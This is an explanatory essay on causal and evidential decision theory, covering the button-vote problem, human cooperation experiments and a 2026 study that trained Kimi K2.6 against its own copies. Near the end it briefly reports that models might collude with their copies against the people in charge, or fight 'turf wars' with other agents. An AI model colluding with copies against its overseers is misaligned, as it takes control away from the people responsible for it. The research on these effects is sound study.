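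When the probability is unknown, we can again use f(0.5)/n to estimate an agent's chance of being pivotal. If she considers every value from 0.25 to 0.75 equally likely, f(0.5) is 2, so her chance is 2 divided by 8 billion, or 2.5 in 10 billion. If she presses blue, she has a 50% chance of dying, since she thinks blue is as likely to lose as to win.

A pivotal vote would save so many people that blue can be the better choice, although these figures seem to favour red. If the others are evenly split, 4 billion of them have pressed blue. Multiplying 4 billion by 2.5 in 10 billion gives one expected life saved, against an expected loss of half a life, her own. A causal agent who values every life equally should therefore press blue. She should press red if she values a stranger's life at less than half of her own, as most people probably do when they are in danger themselves.

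This comparison depends on the agent's estimate of how others will vote, not on the size of the population. The chance of being pivotal is f(0.5)/n, and a pivotal vote saves about n/2 people, so the expected number saved is f(0.5)/2 for any n. The table assumes that her credence about the blue share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The last column shows how much she must value a stranger's life, relative to her own, for blue to be the better choice.

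| Expected blue share | Chance that blue loses | Expected lives saved by her blue vote | Value needed for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 5% | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 42% | 95% | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| 38% | 99% | 0.2 | 4.4 |

If an agent expects 58% of people to press blue, as in Urban's poll, she should press blue even if she is only mildly altruistic. If she expects 38%, she should press red unless she values a stranger's life at more than four times her own.

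These calculations assume that people vote independently once we fix the probability they share, but real voters don't. Families, religious communities and whole countries might tend to choose the same button. A causal agent has to account for this correlation because it is among the other voters, and she can do so by changing the shape of her credence about the final share. If she thinks that large groups will swing together, an even split becomes less likely and f(0.5) falls. She needn't assume independence if she can estimate that density directly.

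Now suppose her choice is correlated with other people's, so that 1% of the world, or 80 million people, will press whichever button she does. An evidential agent calculates that blue is about two percentage points more likely to win if she presses blue. This saves about 80 million expected lives outside the group but loses about 40 million within it. The ratio is still two to one, so an agent who values all lives equally makes the same choice as before. A completely selfish evidential agent still presses red, because the correlation only lowers her own risk of dying from pressing blue from about 50% to 49%.

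The theories disagree about people in between. Suppose an agent values a stranger's life at a hundredth of her own. Under the causal rule, pressing blue gives her a benefit of 0.01 from saving others and a loss of 0.5 from the risk to herself, so she presses red. Under the evidential rule, pressing blue is good news about a net 40 million strangers, which outweighs any risk to herself, so she presses blue. Very small correlations can have this effect, so she needs some reason to think that a group of people would choose as she does and that people unlike her would not react the opposite way.

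### Would people really press blue?

Urban's respondents chose to take part, and they came from one social network. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) used a sample weighted to represent American adult citizens. In early May, 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% were unsure. A second group answered the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red, and 62% chose yellow, 24% chose purple and 14% were unsure.

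The colours therefore made little difference overall, though they may have mattered to Republicans, whose party colour is red. 49% of them chose the cooperative button when it was blue, and 63% when it was yellow. Each group included about 160 Republicans, too few for a precise comparison. Among Democrats, 75% and 73% of the two groups chose the cooperative button, so the survey also suggests that votes on the problem would be correlated within political groups.

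A better sample doesn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody was in danger. Respondents could choose blue just to express concern for other people. Someone who expects a 5% chance of dying might choose differently, especially when she is about to press the button.

*Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) provides some evidence from an experiment with real money. The experimenters put 98 people into groups of seven, and each group played ten rounds. A safe option always paid £1. A cooperative option also paid £1 if at least four members of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. Neutral shapes represented the options. People cooperated 70% of the time, and cooperators formed a majority in 90% of the rounds.

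This needn't be a mistake, even under causal decision theory. If each of the other six cooperates with probability 0.7, a player who cooperates has a 7% chance of losing her £1. She also has about an 18.5% chance of being pivotal, in which case she saves three others £1 each. Cooperating is better if she values £1 of theirs at more than about 13p of her own.

When Konovalov and colleagues doubled the payment to £2, the cooperation rate was 44%, lower than in the groups playing for £1. If higher stakes make people less cooperative, we should expect fewer people to choose blue in a real vote than in a survey. But only two groups played for £2, and in the first round they cooperated as often as the £1 groups. Their rate was lower only after they had seen each other's choices. The two groups may have had bad luck early on, and a £2 payment is a very weak guide to what people would do if their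 lives were at stake.

Knowing the survey results could also change how people vote. A voter who believes 64% will press blue sees little danger in joining them, while one who thinks respondents were only trying to sound generous has a reason to press red. If enough people share either belief, their votes will make it true.

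## Experiments with people and language models

YouGov found that most Americans said they would press blue, but it did not ask them why. Some may have wanted to protect other people, and others may have taken their own preference for blue as a sign that most people would share it. Experimenters try to separate these reasons by varying what people know about each other before they choose.

Suppose a player votes yes in the costly-favour vote and says she expects the other player to vote yes too. She may be generous. If not, she may be treating her own vote as evidence of the other player's, as evidential decision theory recommends. She may falsely believe that her vote influences the other player's, in which case she is following the causal rule. Or she may have voted yes out of habit and then adjusted her belief about the other player to fit.

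### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, graduate students' notes on the paper, the participants thought they were in a medical study of two types of heart, one linked to more illness and earlier death. Half heard that people with the healthier type can bear the cold longer after exercise, and half heard the opposite. Most then kept their arm in the water for more or less time than before, whichever suggested a healthy heart.

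Holding an arm in cold water can't change a person's type of heart, so a causal agent would have ignored what she was told about hearts. But the result doesn't clearly support evidential reasoning. When the experimenters asked, 29 of the 38 students denied having tried to change their times. Most of those 29 concluded that they had the healthier heart, but only two of the nine who admitted trying reached that conclusion. The tickle defence would lead us to expect this, because a student who knows that she is holding out to get a good result learns nothing about her heart by getting it. The act is good news only if she hides her reason from herself, which an evidential agent with full self-knowledge can't do. Expectations may also have changed how the water felt, since a student who assumed that her heart was healthy had reason to expect the second attempt to be easier, or harder, than the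 first.

In the second experiment, participants imagined that they supported Party A in a country where two parties had 4 million supporters each and 4 million voters were independent. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win. A supporter's decision to vote is good news about the result only in the second case, where it suggests that people like her will vote too. Participants in the second group were more willing to vote and more inclined to think that their decision would affect other supporters of the party.

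Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. It fits Grafstein's evidential account of turnout, but the answers about affecting other supporters suggest that some participants believed their own choice would influence others. Wikisum describes all the participants as mistaking a correlation for a cause, although someone could act on the correlation without making that mistake. Another possible explanation is that people feel a stronger duty to vote when they hear that their party's turnout will decide an election. The election was also imaginary, so participants could say they would vote without having to do it.

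### When the other player's choice is known

If a player already knows what the other player has chosen, her own choice can't be evidence about it, and she can't easily imagine that she is influencing it. She should therefore stop cooperating if either of those was her reason, but she has no reason to stop if she cooperates out of generosity.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 80 students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas for money, sometimes knowing the other player's choice and sometimes not. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know.

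Generosity and reciprocity can't easily explain more than about half of the 37% cooperation rate when the other player's choice is unknown. Someone who prefers to defect against both a cooperator and a defector should also defect without knowing which she faces. Only people who would cooperate in at least one of the known cases can consistently cooperate without knowing, and they account for at most 3% + 16% = 19%.

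An evidential agent who thinks the choices are likely to match would behave this way, and so would someone who believed she could influence the other player. Shafir and Tversky suggested an explanation between these two, which they called quasi-magical thinking. People act *as if* they could influence the outcome, although they would deny it if asked. Shafir and Tversky interpreted one-boxing in Newcomb's problem similarly.

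They also had a more general explanation that doesn't involve beliefs about similarity. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, they describe people who would choose an option after either of two events, though for different reasons, but don't choose it before they know which event has happened. A student might book a holiday to celebrate passing an exam or to console herself for failing it, but hesitate while she waits for the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows the other has defected can defect to protect herself, and one who knows the other has cooperated can defect for the extra money. A player who doesn't know has neither reason clearly in mind, and may be drawn to cooperate because mutual cooperation would be best for both.

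This general effect has replicated inconsistently. In 2021, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the original studies, neither of them a prisoner's dilemma, with 890 people online. They reproduced the result for the holiday but not a similar one for gambling. The effect may be weaker than Shafir and Tversky thought. Their prisoner's dilemma experiments also can't show that players were responding to similarity, because none of them varied how alike the players seemed.

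### Similarity thresholds

The psychologist Ilan Fischer did vary it. In his theory, a player forms an impression of how similar the other player is and uses it as the probability that they will choose alike. She then cooperates if that probability is above a threshold set by the payoffs:

threshold = (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

Here R is the payoff to each player if both cooperate, and P the payoff to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In the costly-favour vote, T is 2, S is −1, R is 1 and P is 0, so the threshold is 3/4. Fischer's rule is the same as the evidential rule, though Fischer also intends it to describe what people do.

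In one experiment, 215 undergraduates played the prisoner's dilemma once. Fischer used two sets of payoffs, with thresholds of 0.63 and 0.80, and varied how similar participants thought the other player was to them. The table gives the percentage who cooperated.

| | Less similar | More similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **Threshold 0.80** | 25% | 34% |

People cooperated more when the other player seemed similar and when the threshold was lower, as the theory predicts. Similarity raised cooperation by 26 percentage points at the lower threshold and by 9 at the higher one.

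However, people also tend to like those who resemble them. A player who values the other's payoff at more than half of her own should vote yes in the costly-favour vote, whatever she thinks the other will do. If similarity makes her care more about the other player, it will make her more cooperative without changing her beliefs. Changing the payoffs can't separate the two explanations either. Suppose a yes vote still costs 1 but gives the other player 5. The evidential threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and the weight she must give the other's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so both explanations predict more cooperation.

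### Projecting one's own choice

Fischer's players needed some sign that the other player was like them. The psychologist Joachim Krueger and his colleagues think people assume this without a sign. *Social projection* is the tendency to expect others to do what one does oneself. In *Social projection and person perception in experimental games*, Krueger argues that people predict others' behaviour from their own choices, then choose what is best for themselves given those predictions. A player who projects strongly thinks the other player is much more likely to cooperate if she herself cooperates. Krueger reviews experiments in which stronger projection was associated with more cooperation.

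Many people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas although each would earn more by defecting, according to a 1995 meta-analysis cited in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, Toma and Woltin's commentary on this work. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* claims that projection explains this without assuming that people are unselfish, and correctly predicts how cooperation changes with the payoffs. As Fischer's case shows, that prediction is weak evidence by itself, because unselfish players would respond to the payoffs in a similar way.

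Projection has a clearer advantage over two rival explanations of cooperation when a player's better option depends on what the other player does, as in the both-needed vote. She then needs an estimate of the other's choice, which projection gives her. The first rival explanation, that people care about each other's payoffs, doesn't provide an estimate. Neither does the second, team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should *we* do?" and does her part. Even if both players want the shared 10, each still has to judge whether the other will vote yes.

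But cooperators' tendency to expect cooperation does not show that they project their own choice onto others. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, had 184 people play a prisoner's dilemma and then rank its four outcomes. About 36% ranked mutual cooperation best and cooperating alone worst. People with these preferences want to cooperate if the other player will, so their expectation may have led to their choice, rather than the reverse. Another 39% wanted only to make as much money as possible, and 83% of those defected. They had a reason to defect whatever they expected, so no expectation they reported could conflict with that choice. Projection and ordinary strategic reasoning therefore predict much the same answers in a prisoner's dilemma.

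### A game in which matching is a mistake

Rubinstein and Salant therefore used a game in which a selfish player wants to do the opposite of what the other player does. A safe option always pays 30. A risky option pays 70 if the other player chooses the safe one, and nothing if both take the risk. This is the one-suffices vote with different payoffs. Voting yes is the safe option, and a player who votes no is relying on the other to vote yes. A player who cares only about her average winnings should take the risk if she thinks the probability that the other will play safe is above 3/7, or about 43%.

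The 547 participants were current and former students from many countries, and nearly all the participants had taken a course in game theory. They ranked the outcomes, chose an option, and estimated how several hundred other players would choose. Five randomly chosen pairs received the money from their game. About 74% of participants had selfish preferences, and the main results concern those 408 people. Half of them chose before estimating, and the other half estimated first.

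Among those who chose first, people who played safe thought on average that 60.4% of the others would play safe, while people who took the risk thought that 46.3% would. People reasoning strategically would show the opposite pattern, because the risky option looks better the more they expect others to play safe. The table shows the percentage who played safe at each level of belief, leaving out the two people in each group who were certain that everyone would play safe.

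| Estimated share of others playing safe | Played safe (chose first) | Played safe (estimated first) |
|---|---|---|
| **0–19%** | 11% | 50% |
| **20–39%** | 44% | 36% |
| **40–59%** | 62% | 58% |
| **60–79%** | 70% | 62% |
| **80–99%** | 85% | 63% |

The top row has only 9 and 12 people, but both columns rise across the other rows, when they should fall. Caution could explain why many people prefer a certain 30, but not why people who expect *others* to play safe do so more often themselves, unless cautious people also tend to project their caution onto others.

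These players may have chosen before forming a belief about what others would do, but they did not then adopt a belief that justified their choice. Someone trying to justify playing safe should report that others will take risks, whereas these players reported that others would play safe too.

Acting on evidence is harder to rule out. If a player thinks the other will match her with probability r, whichever option she takes, the risky option is worth 70(1 − r) to her, so the evidential rule favours playing safe when r is above 4/7, or about 57%. On average, those who played safe expected to match about 60% of the others, and those who took the risk expected to match about 54%, so both averages fit the rule. But a person who played safe by instinct and then assumed that others shared the instinct would give the same answers, and this seems a simpler explanation of most people's behaviour.

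Projecting one's own preference onto others can be reasonable because, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out, that preference is a sample of one from the population. Someone who starts by considering every possible share of safe players equally likely should estimate that 2/3 of others will play safe after learning that she wants to, and 1/3 after learning that she doesn't. This 33-point difference is more than twice the 14 points that Rubinstein and Salant found. At 60.4%, the risky option is worth about 42, so unless a causal agent dislikes risk a good deal, playing safe would be an error, and she should use her inclination to estimate what others will do but then act against it.

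Some participants may have done this. People who gave their estimate first were less likely to play safe, and the gap between the two groups' beliefs shrank to about 8 points. Rubinstein and Salant speculate that the question made people expect their opponent to share their instinct to play safe, and so conclude that they would do better to take the risk. They note that people who reason this way haven't considered whether their opponent has had the same thought.

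### How the question changes the belief

In *Biases in Beliefs*, Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that people's reported beliefs depend on whom the question is about. Each participant chose one of several boxes in a game with a partner. The researchers then asked some participants how likely their partner was to have chosen each box. They asked others about someone other than their partner, and the rest about everyone in the session. Since partners were assigned at random, the answers should have been the same.

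People asked about a stranger, or about everyone, projected their own choice. People asked about their own partner tended to choose first and then report a belief that made the choice look sensible. The difference depended on whether the participant was playing against the person in question, not on the number of people, since participants projected onto a single stranger too. A participant's choice looks foolish if it is a bad response to what their partner probably did, but a stranger's choice has no bearing on it.

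Rubinstein and Salant asked about the whole population of players. If they had asked about the opponent instead, they might have found much less projection, or beliefs that leaned the other way. Bauer and Wolff note that the major economic studies that found projection asked about the population, while studies of whether people act on their beliefs usually asked about the opponent. They also found that people played differently when the game's description emphasised the population instead of an opponent, which suggests that the wording affects more than the beliefs people report.

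The researchers advise asking participants about their opponent before they choose, or at the same time. When the researchers did so, 57% of choices were best replies to the stated belief. When they asked afterwards, the figure ranged from 50% to 72%, depending on the wording. So even with the recommended timing, about 43% of choices went against what the causal rule would recommend given the participant's own estimate.

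### The guessing game

People don't always expect others to be like them. In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel published experiments in which students, in groups of 15 to 18, each named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of their group's average won a prize. If everyone else picks at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out and guesses 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning lowers the best guess to 15 and eventually to 0, the only number that is still right when everyone reasons the same way.

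The average first guess was about 37, and nobody chose 0. Many guesses were near 33 or 22, which take one and two steps of level-k reasoning. Guesses fell towards 0 when the same groups played again. Richard Thaler ran a similar contest in the *Financial Times* in 1997, and its readers had longer to think. Their average guess was 18.9, so the winning number was 13, and anyone who had reasoned all the way to 0 lost.

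A player who guesses 22 seems not to think of the others as twins, who would also guess 22. So people who project their preferences onto others may not project their reasoning. The game rewards reasoning slightly further than the other players, so it is natural to assume that they reason slightly less far.

However, we should be careful about inferring players' beliefs from their guesses. Nagel's players did not have to explain their choices. One might pick 33 by taking two-thirds of 50 without considering why others would average 50, and another might pick 22 because she follows the whole argument but thinks most people won't. We also can't learn from the guessing game or the projection studies what people would do if they faced an actual twin, because experimenters can't supply one.

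### Asking language models

Two copies of a language model, an AI system that generates text, can be much more alike than two people. They can have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, and receive exactly the same prompt. Unlike identical deterministic programs, they can still choose differently, because a model usually picks each word partly at random, so the copies share only a probability of cooperating.

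The evidential rule's recommendation depends on what a model knows about its own probability of cooperating. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, works through this for the costly-favour payoffs. If a model knows that it cooperates 70% of the time, for example, it learns nothing more about its copy from its own choice, and the rule favours defecting. If it knows only that its probability is either 0 or 1, it can infer its copy's choice from its own, and the rule favours cooperating. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its own choice makes it 2/3 confident that its copy will choose the same way. That is below the 3/4 needed for cooperating, so the rule favours defecting. A model would have trouble finding out which case it is in, just as a person would struggle to say how often she plays paper in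 rock-paper-scissors.

Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published the first large set of test questions on such problems in 2024. Some questions measure a model's competence and have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others measure its attitudes on matters where theorists disagree. Attitudes varied considerably between models, and the more competent models leaned towards evidential decision theory. Such questions can't show how a model will act when it faces a copy of itself. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested behaviour directly, in a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pot. When models were told that they were playing against themselves rather than "another AI agent", they contributed more in some cases and less in others. But because the game was repeated, even a causal agent may have had a reason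 to cooperate.

### Training a model against its copies

The 2026 note is instead about how training a model in twin dilemmas affects its views. The researchers used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model and 32 prompts, each describing a one-off dilemma with a copy of the same model. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each seller must hold the standard price or slash it. The payoffs are the same as in the costly-favour vote, with holding the price in place of voting yes. In a stranger one, each copy had to write a haiku, and the points depended on whether each copy's poem mentioned a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but the model reliably recognised the problem.

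The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to a prompt, and the researchers scored each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. The training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of these gets 1 against each of the 7 other cooperators and loses 1 against each of the 8 defectors, so it averages (7 − 8) / 15, or −0.07. Each defector gets 2 against each of the 8 cooperators and nothing against the 7 other defectors, so it averages 16 / 15, or 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, and the training therefore favours defection. The same happens with any other mixture:

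| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Defectors always score 1.13 points more than cooperators, but everyone's score falls as defectors become more common. A model that began by always cooperating and ended by always defecting would go from 1 point per game to 0, even though every training step had rewarded the higher-scoring answers.

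This scoring compares the options almost as a causal agent would, holding the other players' choices fixed. All 16 answers come from the same weights, so within a group, the choice in one answer is no evidence about the choice in another. The correlation that an evidential agent would rely on exists only between versions of the model with different weights, which the training never compares. In a related result, James Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that in problems like Newcomb's, a large class of reinforcement learners can settle only on behaviour characteristic of causal decision theory.

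Training would have favoured cooperation if each pair had shared its total points, because every cooperative answer would have added 1 to the total. Selecting whole models by how well they did against their own copies would also have favoured cooperation.

In some prompts, including the haiku, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2. An evidential agent should then cooperate only if she is more than 11/12 confident that the other agent will choose as she does. Two copies that each cooperate with an independent probability of 9/16 average about 2.5 points each, compared with 1 if both always cooperate, so Hofstadter would presumably tell them to defect almost half the time. A model could therefore defect somewhat more often in these prompts without reasoning any more causally, though the training rewards defection well beyond that point.

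### What the model learned

The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, by which time its behaviour had stopped changing. When asked about the market stalls at the first step, it noticed that slashing the price was dominant, then decided that its copy would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. Halfway through training, it still held. At the last step, it mentioned that the other seller was an identical copy, inferred that both would see that slashing was dominant, and slashed its price.

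More surprisingly, the training also affected the model's views on questions it had not been trained on. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, and it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. They also gave it the 130 attitude questions from the current version of Oesterheld's set. On 24 of these, its answer changed from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only causal decision theory supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. On net, about 32% of its purely evidential answers became purely causal.

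After training, the model still did not consistently favour causal decision theory, and its answers depended on the wording of the question. One question mentioned that most users of the online forum LessWrong would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and asked which theory the model agreed with more. It answered "causal" 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards, so it still usually chose the other side. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times.

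Most of the 24 changed answers were about cases somewhat like those in the training. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were dilemmas between copies, and three were stag hunts, which resemble the both-needed vote. Only three were abstract, as were both of the answers that moved the other way. So the evidence that training changed the model's view of the theories comes mainly from asking it directly which one is correct. The questions also offer only two theories, while the non-causal theories the model favored were mostly functional decision theory and its relatives, so some of the answers counted as evidential may have come from functional reasoning.

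The three explanations for people's behaviour may also apply here. Before training, Kimi's written reasoning about the stalls switched between predicting that its copy's answer would match, which is a claim about evidence, and claiming to be choosing for both of them, which sounds like a claim about influence. Kimi also wrote that many puzzles of this kind are designed to elicit cooperation, so it may have been giving the answer it thought was expected. The written reasoning also may not have produced the choice. Training that rewards defection also rewards whatever arguments come before it, so the model may have learned to produce arguments from dominance, which then appear when someone asks it about decision theory.

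Whether these attitudes matter in practice depends on how people use the models. According to the note, models that reason causally may find it harder to collude with their copies against the people in charge, but may also be more likely to get into "turf wars" with agents they are supposed to work with.

The researchers tested one model and designed the training to make the effect easy to detect. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on problems that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. Companies may do far more multi-agent training than this experiment did, but that training would probably push models towards causal reasoning more weakly and less consistently, and other training might cancel the effect. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in models that people actually use. They suggest that one team next try to produce the effect with more realistic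 training while another looks for ways to prevent it.
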